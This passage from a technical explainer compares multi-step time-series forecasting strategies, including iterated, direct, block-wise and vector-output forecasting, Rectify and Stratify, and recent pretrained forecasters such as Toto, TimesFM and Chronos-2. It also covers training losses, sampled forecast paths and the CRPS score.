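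Published definitions of DirRec differ in an important detail, which is the intermediate values used to train the models. Ben Taieb and colleagues train each model on the observed values and substitute forecasts only when using the model to forecast. Each model is then a one-step model with more lags than the one before. In the missing-lag example from the section on separate models, each value is 0.6 times the value two steps earlier plus noise. The first model has only one lag, which doesn't help predict the next value. The second has two lags, so fitting it recovers the slope of 0.6 and the two-step forecast is correct.

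Ben Taieb and Atiya instead train each model on the earlier models' forecasts. If all the models are linear, those forecasts are weighted sums of the observed lags, so they add no information and DirRec reduces to ordinary direct forecasting. Under the other definition, DirRec with linear models amounts to iteration with a growing number of lags.

### A 24-hour forecast with blocks of 1, 6 and 24

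With H = 24 and six-hour blocks, the direct-block strategy trains four models. The first forecasts hours 1 to 6, the second hours 7 to 12, and so on, all from observed values. Block-wise iteration trains only the model for the first six hours and runs it four times, feeding forecasts back three times instead of the 23 times in one-step iteration. With one-hour blocks, these strategies are ordinary direct and iterated forecasting, and with a single 24-hour block, both are vector output.

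The noisy instrument from the section on flat forecasts illustrates the effect of block length in block-wise iteration with one lag. Its signal has a coefficient of φ = 0.95 and makes up a share λ = 0.8 of the recorded variance. One-step iteration discounted the latest reading for noise at every step, when it should have done so only once. Iteration with blocks of s hours discounts it once per block, so the slope at hour 24 is λ^(24/s) × φ²⁴.

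The middle columns below give the MSE with unlimited data, as a share of the recorded variance. The last column gives the approximate MSE that estimation adds with 240 hourly observations in a different case, where the readings are exact and the one-lag model is correct.

| Block length | Noisy readings, hour 12 | Noisy readings, hour 24 | Exact readings, added by estimation at hour 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
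| 1 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.022 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.026 |
| 24 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.057 |

Blocks of six hours are a good compromise here because they remove most of the bias that iteration causes and add little variance. The best block length depends on the example, however, and ranges from one hour when the readings are exact and the model is correct to a single 24-hour block when the readings are noisy and data is unlimited.

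Block-wise iteration can also produce jumps between blocks. If the latest noisy reading is 10 units above the mean, the forecast is 5.9 units above it at hour 6 but only 4.5 at hour 7, because the second pass discounts for noise again. Within each block, the forecast falls by only 5% an hour. A visible step at every block boundary is a sign that feedback is distorting the forecast.

### Rectify

In Rectify, a strategy that Ben Taieb and Hyndman (2012), in *Recursive and direct multi-step forecasting*, proposed, direct models correct an iterated forecast instead of replacing it:

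1. Fit a linear one-step model and iterate it from every point in the training data.
2. At each horizon, subtract the iterated forecasts from the outcomes.
3. Fit a separate nonlinear model for each horizon that predicts this difference from the observed lags.
4. Add the predicted difference to the iterated forecast.

The correction may be much simpler than the whole h-step function. In the earlier quadratic example, f(y) = 1 − 0.9y², a direct two-step model has to learn a curve with a fourth-power term. Curvature bias makes the iterated forecast from the exact one-step model too high by 0.081 everywhere, so the correction is a single constant.

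Even a constant correction has to be estimated from data. At the starting value in that example, the outcome has a variance of 0.278. If the variance is similar elsewhere, estimating the correction from n pairs adds roughly 0.278/n to the MSE and removes a squared bias of 0.0066, so the correction lowers the MSE only when n exceeds about 42.

Rectify's base is linear, so for a series like this one the correction would have to supply almost all of the curve, and the advantage over direct forecasting would be small. But a linear base is hard to overfit. A very flexible base could fit the training data so closely that the corrections had almost no differences to learn from, even if the base did badly on new data.

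Ben Taieb and Hyndman tested Rectify on simulated linear and nonlinear series and on data from the M3 and NN5 forecasting competitions. It was always better than, or comparable to, the better of iterated and direct forecasting. Rectify may not be much more accurate than a well-chosen single strategy, but it is a safer choice when you don't know which strategy is better.

Real series often need only small corrections to a linear forecast, and a flexible model can add more noise than it removes. The follow-up, *Boosting multi-step autoregressive forecasts* (2014), therefore builds the correction at each horizon by boosting, which adds up many weak models that each make a small adjustment.

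### The NN5 comparison

Ben Taieb and colleagues tested all of these strategies except Rectify and block-wise iteration on the 111 series of the NN5 competition. Each series records daily withdrawals from a cash machine in the United Kingdom over 735 days, and the task was to forecast the next 56 days. The series have strong weekly patterns, outliers and gaps.

Every strategy used nearest neighbours, with about 24 lags on average. Ben Taieb and colleagues ran the strategies with and without first removing seasonal patterns, and with and without input selection. They either chose a single number of neighbours, K, or averaged the forecasts from many values of K, with equal or unequal weights. This made twelve configurations, although the block strategies ran only in the six without input selection.

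The table gives the average percentage error (sMAPE) on the final 56 days for three of the configurations without input selection. The averages over K use equal weights.

| Strategy | Seasonality left in, average over K | Seasonality removed, single K | Seasonality removed, average over K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated | 23.71 | 23.12 | 21.39 |
| Direct | 23.06 | 23.98 | 21.65 |
| DirRec | 40.37 | 23.51 | 21.58 |
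| Vector output, K chosen by error | 21.55 | 21.11 | 20.27 |
| Vector output, K chosen by autocorrelation | 21.57 | 20.25 | 20.18 |
| Direct blocks, one chosen length | 22.27 | 20.85 | 20.18 |

A vector-output or block strategy had the lowest error in all twelve configurations. The best vector-output version ranked significantly ahead of direct forecasting in ten and ahead of iteration in seven. Errors usually differed by one to three percentage points. Removing the seasonal patterns made about as much difference, and averaging over K helped the weaker strategies most.

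Without input selection, direct and vector-output nearest neighbours use the same lags to search for similar stretches. They differ mainly in how often they set the number of neighbours, K: the direct version sets it 56 times and the vector-output version sets it once. Much of the gain therefore probably came from steadier choices of K rather than from better modelling of how future values depend on one another.

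Ben Taieb and colleagues tested one way of choosing K that ignored forecast errors. For each K, they appended the forecast to the series and compared the autocorrelations of the extended series with those of the original, then kept the K with the closest match. With seasonality removed and a single K, this rule had an error of 20.25%, compared with 21.11% for choosing K by past accuracy. The advantage practically disappeared when they averaged over K.

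DirRec failed badly when the data still contained seasonal patterns. Its last model had 55 earlier forecasts among its inputs, which probably made it hard to find past stretches that were similar in relevant ways.

Ben Taieb and colleagues call the choice of block length critical. They tried choosing one length using validation data, and they also tried averaging the forecasts from several lengths. Neither clearly improved on a single block of 56 days. With seasonality left in and forecasts averaged over K, the error was 22.27% for choosing one length, 21.73% for averaging over lengths, and 21.55% for the single block. With seasonality removed, all three errors were between 20.1% and 20.4%.

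The results are limited evidence about other kinds of model or data, since all 111 series come from cash machines and every strategy used nearest neighbours. However, the ranking of strategies was largely the same on an earlier stretch of the data as on the final 56 days. The vector-output configuration that had the lowest error on the earlier stretch had an error of 20.28% on the final 56 days, which would have beaten the competition's best machine-learning entry, at 20.4%.

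### Simulations that separate bias from variance

A real series is observed only once, so it can't show how much a forecast would change with a different training sample. Ben Taieb and Atiya therefore used three simulated processes. For each process, they generated 2,000 training series of each length, with lengths ranging from 50 to 400 observations. Two of the processes, one linear and one nonlinear, came from models of yearly sunspot numbers. The third, also nonlinear, shifts smoothly between two patterns of behaviour depending on its latest value.

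They fitted nearest neighbours and small neural networks with at most five hidden units, and forecast from 2,000 test points. They estimated the conditional means by simulating 30,000 possible futures from each test point. The difference between the average forecast over the training series and the conditional mean gave the bias, and the spread of the forecasts around that average gave the variance.

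Vector output generally had the lowest variance, which made it most attractive for short series and long horizons. Its main weakness was a very high bias at the first few steps, which Ben Taieb and Atiya attribute to long horizons dominating the loss. Direct forecasting improved relative to the others as the series grew longer, and with 400 observations it usually had the lowest bias. With neural networks, its variance was often high because each network could overfit differently.

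Iteration was erratic, but it did well when the form of the model matched the process. This happened with small neural networks on both sunspot processes, which the networks could represent exactly.

Ben Taieb and Atiya also tested training on whole rollouts, which had about the same variance as vector output but generally higher bias.

The strategy they recommend most widely is to share errors only between neighbouring horizons. The model for step 6, for example, trains on the errors at steps 5, 6 and 7. Each horizon still has its own model, but that model has more errors to learn from, and distant horizons cannot distort the models for early ones. In the simulations, this kept both bias and variance fairly low in most conditions. They tried only groups of three horizons, so the results do not show whether wider groups would have done better.

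These series were much shorter than most modern datasets. With tens of thousands of observations, sharing usually saves less variance.

### Combining any base with any correction

*Stratify* (Green, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) generalises Rectify to put the strategies into a common framework. A base model or set of models makes a forecast, and a second model or set, the corrector, predicts the base's errors. Each can use direct blocks, block-wise iteration or a block version of DirRec, and their block lengths can differ. For example, the base might forecast 24 hours in two iterated blocks of 12, while the corrector predicts the errors for all 24 hours at once.

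They tested this on 18 datasets, which covered traffic, electricity, weather, exchange rates and health and included a simulated Mackey–Glass series. The horizons were 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps, always with 160 lags. The models were random forests, simple feed-forward networks, recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers. They tried every combination of strategies only with the feed-forward networks, because direct strategies require so many models at long horizons. With the other four model types, they used block-wise iteration for both the base and the corrector.

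The best new combination had a lower MSE than the best existing strategy in more than 84% of 1,080 experiments. The average reduction was 5% for random forests, 14% for feed-forward networks, 15% for transformers, 25% for LSTMs and 28% for recurrent networks.

The 84% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because there were many more new strategies than existing ones. A horizon of 10 allows four block lengths (1, 2, 5 and 10), which gives four existing strategies and up to 16 new ones, each pairing an iterated base with a corrector. If all were equally good, a new strategy would have the lowest error by chance about four times in five. At a horizon of 80, which allows ten block lengths, this would happen about nine times in ten. The average reductions in error have the same problem, because they also compare the best of a large group with the best of a small one.

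Average ranks are more informative, because each one covers a single strategy across all 216 experiments with a given type of model. The four model types restricted to block-wise iteration all had the same best-ranked strategy, in which a base covers the horizon in two passes and a corrector covers it in one. For feed-forward networks, the three best strategies all had a base of two direct blocks. For recurrent networks and LSTMs, the top four combinations all had a full-horizon corrector and ranked significantly above every existing strategy.

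Some of this gain may come from using more parameters. Every network had two hidden layers of 100 units, whatever its role, so an iterated base with an iterated corrector had roughly twice as many parameters as an iterated model alone. Comparing each pair with a single larger network would show how much of the gain comes from splitting the task between two networks.

### Choosing a block length

Half the horizon is therefore a sensible first guess for the base, such as 12-hour blocks for a 24-hour forecast. But Green and colleagues found that the strategies' ranks varied widely between tasks and that none was consistently best. When they compared only the existing strategies for feed-forward networks, none ranked significantly above another.

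Earlier studies also reached different conclusions. Green and colleagues cite three that favour direct forecasting, one that favours multi-output strategies and one that favours iteration. They used different data and models, which probably explains much of the difference. *Tsururu* (Kostromina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice of training approach as underexplored and offers a software library for switching between strategies.

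No published rule predicts the best block length from a series' characteristics, so the forecaster has to compare several on past data. For H = 24, lengths of 1, 6, 12 and 24 cover most of the range. Each comparison should use many forecast dates, because a single 24-hour test contains only one outcome per horizon. Green and colleagues found that performance often changes fairly smoothly with block length, so a coarse search may be enough.

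Plotting the error for each horizon can suggest what to change. If a vector-output model does worse than a one-step model in the first few hours, the long horizons are probably dominating its loss, and a shorter first block or a weighted loss may help. If the error jumps at each block boundary, longer blocks or more lags are worth trying. When several block lengths have nearly the same error, the forecaster can average their forecasts instead of choosing one based on a small difference that may be due to chance.

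## What current neural and pretrained forecasters do

Early neural forecasters usually predicted one value at a time, feeding each prediction back in as input for the next. Most leading forecasters now output hundreds of steps in a single pass. Accuracy improved over the same period, but developers also changed the networks and the training data, and only a few recent experiments isolate the effect of predicting many steps at once.

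### From one value at a time to the whole horizon

DeepAR, a recurrent network that David Salinas and colleagues published in 2020, is an iterated forecaster. It predicts a probability distribution for the next value, samples a value from it, and uses that value as its next input. N-BEATS, from 2019, is a deep stack of fully connected layers that outputs all H values at once.

Iteration was still more popular at that time. The literature review *Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* attributes this partly to iteration's similarity to well-studied autoregressive models and partly to the short horizons researchers were testing. Direct forecasting was also thought to require a lot of computation because it had traditionally used a separate model for each horizon, but a neural network needs only a wider output layer to predict them all.

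In 2021, Informer used much longer inputs and horizons than earlier studies had. It is a Transformer, a network whose attention layers let each position draw on information from the others, and it outputs the whole horizon in one pass. Papers on neural networks usually call this "direct forecasting", although it uses one vector-output model rather than a separate model for each horizon. Informer had lower errors than DeepAR and several other recurrent and statistical models, and more long-horizon Transformers followed.

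Informer differed from DeepAR in both architecture and strategy, so its lower errors could have come from either. Zeng and colleagues pointed this out in 2023 and suspected that the Transformers had done well mainly because their competitors were iterated. To test this, they built simple linear models that output the whole horizon. One of these, DLinear, splits the input into a trend and a remainder and applies a single linear layer to each. The linear models beat several Transformers on multiple benchmarks. A linear vector-output model is equivalent to a set of direct regressions, so these models are close to a method that economists had used for decades.

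This result weakened the case for attention, because the linear models and the Transformers both predicted the whole horizon at once. It did not measure how much whole-horizon output helps, which would require training the same architecture with and without it. The linear models also handled each variable separately, while many of the Transformers mixed them together. Later Transformers that kept the variables separate, such as PatchTST, performed much better.

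Architecture can still matter when every model uses the same forecasting strategy. Saidd (2026), in *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting*, gave nine architectures the same tuning budget and trained each to output the whole horizon. The models forecast hourly prices for 12 assets (currencies, share indices and cryptocurrencies) over horizons of 4 and 24 hours. ModernTCN, a convolutional network, had the lowest error in 18 of 24 comparisons. PatchTST had the second-best average rank, and DLinear ranked in the middle. But on average the models predicted the direction of the price change correctly only 50.08% of the time, so the differences in error don't show that any of them could anticipate price movements.

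### Pretrained forecasters and patches

Pretrained forecasters, also called time-series foundation models, learn once from a large, varied collection of series and then forecast new ones, as Panda does for chaotic systems. Developers don't know what horizon each user will need, so the model has to produce forecasts of many lengths.

Most of these models take in and output patches, which are short runs of consecutive values. A forecast of H values requires H/(K × P) passes, rounded up, where P is the number of values in a patch and K is the number of patches the model outputs per pass (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *One Patch, Three Roles*).

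The two versions of Toto, a forecaster from the monitoring company Datadog, show how much this number can vary. Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026), in *Toto 2.0*, describe both. Suppose a user has 2,048 past values and wants the next 512. Toto 1.0 uses patches of 64 values and works as follows:

1. Divide the history into 32 patches.
2. Predict the next patch, which covers steps 1 to 64.
3. Add that patch to the input and predict steps 65 to 128.
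4. Continue until eight passes have covered all 512 steps.

This is block-wise iteration. In the last pass, seven of the 39 input patches are the model's own predictions. Toto 2.0 uses patches of 32 values and needs only one pass:

1. Divide the history into 64 patches.
2. Add 16 placeholder patches, marked as unobserved.
3. Run the network once and read off the forecasts for all 16 placeholders.

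The same forecast would take 512 passes with the original Chronos, which outputs one value at a time, and four with the original TimesFM, a Google model that takes in patches of 32 values and outputs patches of 128. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) notes that a later version, TimesFM-2.5, needs fewer passes because its output patches are longer than its input patches.

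The table compares earlier and newer versions of the main families:

| Family | Earlier version, output per pass | Newer version, output per pass |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos | One value | Chronos-2: whole horizon up to a maximum length, in patches of 16 |
| TimesFM | One patch of 128 | TimesFM-3: whole horizon, in patches of 64 |
| Moirai | Version 1.1: whole horizon | Moirai 2.0: one or more of the next patches |
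| TiRex | Whole horizon | TiRex-2: whole horizon |
| Toto | One patch of 64 | Toto 2.0: whole horizon, in patches of 32 |
| Timestral | (new in 2026) | Up to 1,024 values, in patches of 32 |

Moirai is the exception to the general trend, since its newer version predicts patches in sequence. Google moved TimesFM away from this approach. Jain and Sen (2026) say in *TimesFM-3* that generating one patch at a time caused delays, extra computation and compounding errors. Khwaja and colleagues give similar reasons for changing Toto.

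### Training a model to fill in the future

TiRex introduced contiguous patch masking, the training method that Toto 2.0 and TimesFM-3 now use. It hides runs of consecutive patches during training, and the network learns to predict them from the data left visible. The trained network can then treat the future as one more gap to fill. Developers set the maximum length of each run, which is five patches in TiRex and 16 patches (512 values) in Toto 2.0. *HART* (2026), which describes a newer model trained this way, explains that neighbouring runs can join, so some gaps are longer than the maximum. *FlexCast* (2026) also treats forecasting as filling in a gap, and varies the gap's position and the share of the series that it hides.

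The approach also works with recurrent networks such as TiRex, which treats future patches as missing values instead of feeding its forecasts back (*Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, 2026). The network still processes these placeholders in order and updates its memory at each one. Recurrence also means that updating a forecast when new data arrive takes little computation. In *TiRex-2*, Podest, Pichler and colleagues (2026) report that the computation per new patch stays constant, and that forecasts showed no sign of worsening after the model had processed 32 million time steps of a continuous stream. Those steps were real observations, so the result tests the model's long-term memory but doesn't show how well it forecasts far ahead.

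When a patch is masked during training so that the network can learn to predict it, the patch is also missing from the history for every later prediction in the same series. *Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving each patch two entries in the network, one holding the observed values and the other a blank for the network to fill in. The blanks can draw on earlier observed entries, but the observed entries never draw on the blanks. The same patch can therefore be a target for one forecast and part of the history for the next. The extra entries roughly double the number that the network has to process in training.

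Even a model that forecasts in a single pass may feed back some of its own predictions. Timestral scales each patch by the mean and standard deviation of all the values before it. During forecasting, some of those values are still unknown, so the model uses its own median forecasts in their place. An error in the early medians can shift or stretch later patches slightly.

For very long horizons, most of these models return to iteration. Khwaja and colleagues found that Toto 2.0's single-pass forecasts generally stayed stable up to about 768 steps on artificial signals. Beyond that, they recommend forecasting in blocks, with the median forecasts from each block treated as observations when the model forecasts the next. Timestral does the same after 1,024 steps, so it needs eight passes to forecast 8,192 steps. Because the medians are treated as observations, each new pass doesn't account for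 the uncertainty in the earlier forecasts.

### Changing only the number of steps per pass

The developers' reasons for avoiding feedback are plausible, but comparing two versions of a model does not test them, because so much else changes between versions. Kim, Lee and Song (2026), in *Dynamic Multi-Step Decoding for Time-Series Foundation Models*, ran a cleaner test by keeping Chronos-2 as released and changing only how many steps it forecast before feeding its predictions back.

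They used fev-bench, a collection of 100 forecasting tasks from seven domains, and measured the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the average absolute error by a measure of the series' typical variation. The table shows how much higher the average error was than with a single pass over the whole horizon:

| Steps per pass | All 100 tasks | 19 tasks with horizons over 128 steps |
|---|---|---|
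| 16 | 3.1% | 10.7% |
| 32 | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| 64 | 0.2% | 0.6% |

With 16 steps per pass, the forecasts were worse on all 19 of the longest tasks. The differences for 64 steps are small enough to be due to chance. The averages over all tasks understate the effect of feedback, because 34 of them have horizons of 16 steps or fewer and need only one pass.

This is good evidence against iterating Chronos-2 unnecessarily, but weaker evidence against iteration in general. Chronos-2 learned to forecast from real histories, so its own point forecasts are unfamiliar input. A model trained for iteration might lose less accuracy.

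The best schedule also varied between forecasts. When Kim and colleagues used the true outcomes to help choose a schedule for each forecast, the error fell by 3.25% overall and by 9.13% on the longest tasks. A trained selector without access to the outcomes reduced the error by only 0.20% and 0.68%, and made forecasts on the longest tasks about 100 times slower. Much of the larger reduction probably came from choosing schedules that did well by chance. Choosing one fixed schedule for each task from past data did not help, and averaging the forecasts from four schedules made them significantly worse than a single pass.

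### Changing the patch length

In *Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models*, Yehya, Pantea and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of Transformer with different patch lengths. One kind predicts the whole horizon in a single pass, while the other predicts one patch at a time and feeds its median prediction back as input. Both had about 255 million parameters and used the same mixture of training data. They tested the models on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 97 tasks (55 with short horizons, 21 medium and 21 long).

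The single-pass models forecast better with shorter patches. With the same length of history, patches of 8 values had a lower MASE than patches of 16, 32 or 64 on 57 of the 97 tasks. The patch-by-patch models did best on average with patches of 64, and worse with shorter or longer ones. The best length also depended on the horizon. Patches of 16 most often had the lowest MASE on the short tasks, while patches of 128 did best on the medium and long tasks.

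The difference makes sense because, in a patch-by-patch model, shorter patches preserve more detail in the input but also require more rounds of feedback. A 512-step forecast takes 32 passes with patches of 16 steps and four with patches of 128. In a single-pass model, shorter patches add detail without adding feedback. Datadog similarly cut Toto's patch length from 64 to 32 when it moved to single-pass forecasts.

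Yehya and colleagues always used the same length for input and output patches, so they could not separate the effects of the two lengths. Kim and colleagues report that the original TimesFM's long-horizon accuracy improved steadily, on average, as its developers lengthened only the output patches.

The most accurate model in the patch-length study was a single-pass model with patches of 8, but it took about eight times as much computation to train as the best patch-by-patch model. Forecasting in a single pass may not explain all of its advantage in accuracy, because the two kinds of model also scaled their inputs differently and had different output layers. A few configurations, including the patch-by-patch model with patches of 16, were trained only once.

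### Fewer passes with the same errors

Making fewer passes can speed up a forecast without making it more accurate. Li and colleagues trained patch-by-patch models, froze them, and added small networks that output several later patches at once. They trained these networks to imitate the forecasts that each frozen model would have produced by feedback. With eight patches per pass, forecasting was 5.5 times faster and about as accurate as before, because the added networks removed most of the feedback but had learned to reproduce the errors it causes.

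They also trained the same small networks to predict the real future. In 15 of 21 runs, these were less accurate than the networks trained to imitate the frozen model. A likely reason is that real outcomes contain unpredictable noise, whereas the frozen model's forecasts, though slightly wrong, are smooth and much easier to learn.

Some of the remaining error at long range came from seasonal patterns. Li and colleagues moved each forecast part of the way towards the historical average for the same point in the cycle. This reduced the MSE at 720 steps by an average of 2.5% across seven datasets.

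Other results favour moderate blocks over a single long output. *To See Far, Look Close* (Ma, Mu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight neural models and found that they often did better when trained on a shorter horizon and iterated than when trained on the full horizon.

### What the leaderboards can show

GIFT-Eval and fev-bench are the usual benchmarks for comparing pretrained forecasters. GIFT-Eval draws its tasks from 23 datasets in areas such as energy, retail and finance. It divides each model's error by that of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the values from the last season, and averages these ratios over the tasks.

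In June 2026, Khwaja and colleagues reported that Toto 2.0 ranked first among pretrained models on GIFT-Eval. By the end of August, TimesFM-3 had the best average rank on both benchmarks, and in October Timestral took first place on both. All three can forecast the whole horizon in one pass, so one-pass forecasting is compatible with the best accuracy now available.

On GIFT-Eval, Toto's average rank for probabilistic accuracy improved from 35.1 for version 1.0 to 20.3 for the largest version 2.0 model. Even a 2.0 model with 22 million parameters ranked 26.8, better than Toto 1.0, which has 151 million. These rankings cannot show that the strategy caused the improvement, because Datadog also changed the training data, the patch length, the optimiser and how the model represents uncertainty. Such choices can matter a lot even when the strategy stays roughly the same. A Timestral model with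 28 million parameters beat the largest Toto 2.0 model, which has 2.5 billion, on every accuracy measure that Petralia and colleagues report for GIFT-Eval and fev-bench.

According to *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), TimesFM-3 removes strong linear trends from its inputs before forecasting. This could affect long-range accuracy a lot on a series that keeps growing, however many passes the model uses to produce the forecast.

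The ranking of models can change with the benchmark. On GIFT-Eval, TiRex-2 did better than a version of Chronos-2 trained only on synthetic data, but on fev-bench, the standard Chronos-2 did better than TiRex-2. Neither model normally uses its own forecasts as inputs at these horizons, so iteration does not explain the difference.

Overall scores are also a poor guide to long-range accuracy, because more than half of the GIFT-Eval tasks have short horizons. In the experiment with Chronos-2, feeding forecasts back every 16 steps reduced accuracy more than three times as much on the longest fev-bench tasks as on the whole benchmark. Someone who needs forecasts several hundred steps ahead should compare models on tasks of that length and include a seasonal baseline.

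That baseline can be hard to beat at very long range. Khwaja and colleagues tested Toto 2.0 on an artificial signal with three cycles, of 20, 100 and 500 steps, forecasting in blocks up to 8,192 steps ahead. The smallest model's forecasts became flat or noisy. The largest kept the general pattern but lost some of its structure. A properly fitted seasonal model would have reproduced that structure exactly. Toto 1.0 and Chronos-2 lost the pattern earlier than the larger Toto 2.0 models.

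### Losses that account for dependent future steps

Whole-horizon models usually learn by minimising the sum of the errors at each step, which ignores dependence between future values. Several proposed losses are designed to use that dependence.

One option is to weight pairs of errors. If e is the vector of H forecast errors, the loss becomes eᵀWe, where the matrix W sets the weight of each pair. Ordinary squared error is a special case in which W gives no weight to pairs of errors from different steps. As long as the loss is positive whenever there is any error, the best forecast is still the conditional mean at every step because, as in the single-step proof, the cross term averages to zero.

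A weighted loss therefore can't improve a flexible model with unlimited data. For an ordinary linear regression in which every output uses the same inputs, weighting changes nothing even with limited data. The fitted coefficients must satisfy W × Σexᵀ = 0, where x is the list of inputs and the sum runs over the training examples. Since W is invertible, this is equivalent to Σexᵀ = 0, the condition for the unweighted loss. Weighting can help a neural network, whose outputs share hidden units, so that fitting one output better can make another worse. It can also help a model that is too simple to express the conditional mean.

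Another option is to transform the forecast and the outcome before comparing them. FreDF, a training method for neural forecasters, adds a term to the loss based on the absolute differences between the Fourier transforms of the forecast and the outcome, which describe each sequence as a sum of cycles. The differences must be absolute because a suitably scaled Fourier transform doesn't change the total squared error, so squaring them would give the same loss as comparing the sequences directly.

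The two-step example from the previous section, in which the next values are equally likely to be 1 and 1 or −1 and −1, shows what the absolute version does. For two steps, the Fourier transform consists of their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. The expected losses are:

| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error at each step | Absolute error after the transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
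| 1 and 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 1 and −1 | 4 | 2 | 2.83 |

The first two losses give the same score to a forecast of 1 and 1, which may happen, and a forecast of 1 and −1, which can't. The transformed loss distinguishes them, but it gives 1 and 1 the same score as 0 and 0, even though 1 and 1 has twice the squared error. A loss of this kind can therefore make a forecast path more plausible without making it more accurate, and may even make it less accurate.

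Benchmarks that average the squared error over the horizon don't measure whether the forecast path is plausible. If a new loss lowers the error on such a benchmark, it has probably made the network easier to train or less prone to overfitting. A better-tuned ordinary loss might do the same. Saidd lists unequal tuning and reliance on a single training run as common faults in comparisons of neural forecasters. Unequal tuning is especially likely with a new loss, because it usually has an extra weight to tune. A fair test would train the same network with both losses, give both the same tuning budget, and repeat the training several times.

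A linear whole-horizon model is a useful control for testing a weighted squared loss. Its fully fitted coefficients are the same with or without the weighting, so any apparent improvement must come from some other part of the training, such as when it stops or how strongly it shrinks the coefficients, rather than from the dependence between future steps.

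## Forecasting a range of futures instead of one line

A model trained on squared error predicts one value per horizon, and those values may not form a plausible path. To get plausible paths, or the probability of an event, a forecaster can iterate a one-step model, drawing each next value at random from the predicted distribution instead of using its average. Each run produces one possible future, and many runs together show how likely different futures are.

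### Sampling many paths

The one-step model has to predict a probability distribution for the next value. The simplest version adds normal noise to an ordinary forecast, with the same variance as the model's past errors. DeepAR, the recurrent network described in the previous section, learns the distribution's parameters instead. The procedure is then:

1. Start from the latest observed values.
2. Compute the distribution of the next value and draw one value from it at random.
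3. Add that value to the inputs, as in ordinary iteration.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the path has H values.
5. Go back to the observed values and generate another path with new draws, as many times as needed.

The average of the paths at each horizon estimates the conditional mean, even when the model is nonlinear. In the earlier example with f(y) = 1 − 0.9y², the one-step forecast is 0.775. If the noise is equally likely to be 0.3 or −0.3, the next value is 1.075 or 0.475, and applying f to these gives −0.040 and 0.797. Their average, 0.378, is the true conditional mean, whereas iterating without noise gave 0.459. Sampling therefore removes the curvature bias without a separate model for each horizon.

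Sampling takes more computation because it needs many paths to give an accurate average. With normal noise, the two-step outcome has a variance of 0.278, so the average of 50 paths has a typical sampling error of 0.075, nearly as large as the bias of 0.081 that sampling removes. With 1,000 paths, the typical error falls to 0.017.

At long range the average of the paths flattens, as it should, while each path keeps rising and falling like the real series. A single path is a poor point forecast because its expected squared error is twice that of the conditional mean. Paths are useful for questions that depend on several steps at once, such as how long a dry spell will last.

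### When the one-step distribution is wrong

Sampling random paths does not correct a bad one-step model. In the earlier example, a fitted slope of 1.02 instead of 0.98 made the forecast explode. The average of the sampled paths explodes in the same way, and after 100 steps their spread is about seven times too wide.

Some faults are harder to see because the range at each hour looks right. For example, sampling from a one-lag model of the noisy instrument's readings, from the section on flat forecasts, gives hourly values with exactly the right long-run variance. But the correlation between simulated readings fades too quickly. At ten hours apart it is 0.06, compared with 0.48 for real readings. High hours therefore cancel low ones too often, and the simulated 24-hour totals have a standard deviation about a third too small.

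Paths from one fitted model also leave out estimation error, because every path uses the same coefficients. To include part of that uncertainty, a forecaster can fit several models, either to resampled data or from different random starting points, and draw some paths from each.

### Quantile forecasts and a two-day total

Direct models can also forecast a range. The 90% quantile is the value that the outcome has a 90% chance of staying below. To estimate it, the forecaster fits a model with a loss that weights each unit of error by 0.9 when the outcome is above the forecast and by 0.1 when it is below. Raising the forecast slightly lowers the expected loss in proportion to 0.9 times the chance of an outcome above it, and raises it in proportion to 0.1 times the chance of one below it. These effects balance when 90% of outcomes fall below the forecast. A model for each horizon, or one model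 with many outputs, can produce several quantiles this way without feeding forecasts back in as inputs.

These quantiles describe each horizon separately. Suppose a gas supplier can deliver 220 units over the next two days, and demand on each day has a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. The 90% quantile is 112.8 on both days. The chance of running short depends on something the quantiles leave out, the correlation between the two days:

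| Correlation between days | Standard deviation of the total | Chance that the total exceeds 220 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 10.0 | 2.3% |
| 0 | 14.1 | 7.9% |
| 0.8 | 19.0 | 14.6% |

A cold spell usually lasts more than a day, so a high correlation between the two days is most likely. With sampled paths, the supplier adds up the two days in each path and uses the share of totals above 220 as the estimated chance of exceeding that level. If the true chance is 14.6%, the estimate has a standard error of five percentage points with 50 paths and about 1.1 with 1,000.

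The difference can change a decision. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a weather model discussed below, uses the standard rule that it is worth preparing for an event whenever its chance exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss from being unprepared. If reserve gas costs a tenth as much as a shortage, the supplier should buy it when the correlation is 0.8 but not when it is 0.

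A supplier who only needs the two-day total could fit a direct model to past two-day totals instead of simulating paths. But any other quantity, such as the highest demand in a week, would need its own model. If the one-step model is good enough, the supplier can calculate all of these quantities from the same set of paths.

### The continuous ranked probability score

Squared error can't judge a range of futures, so forecasters need a different score. The most common choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and let y be the outcome. Then

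CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

where 1[z ≥ y] equals 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. For a forecast of a single value, this is the absolute error. For a set of sampled values x₁ to x_N, called an ensemble, it becomes

CRPS = average of |xᵢ − y| − ½ × average of |xᵢ − xⱼ|

where the second average covers all pairs of members. The first term rewards members close to the outcome. The second gives credit for spread, so the members have no reason to crowd together at a compromise.

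At each threshold z, the score is the squared error of a probability forecast for a yes-or-no event. The best forecast under squared error is the conditional mean, which for such an event is its true probability. So the expected CRPS is lowest when the forecast probabilities are right at every threshold.

The first section's example, in which tomorrow's value is 0 or 10 with equal probability, shows the contrast with squared error:

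| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Always 0 | 50 | 5 |
| Random draws, 0 or 10 with equal probability | 50 | 2.5 |

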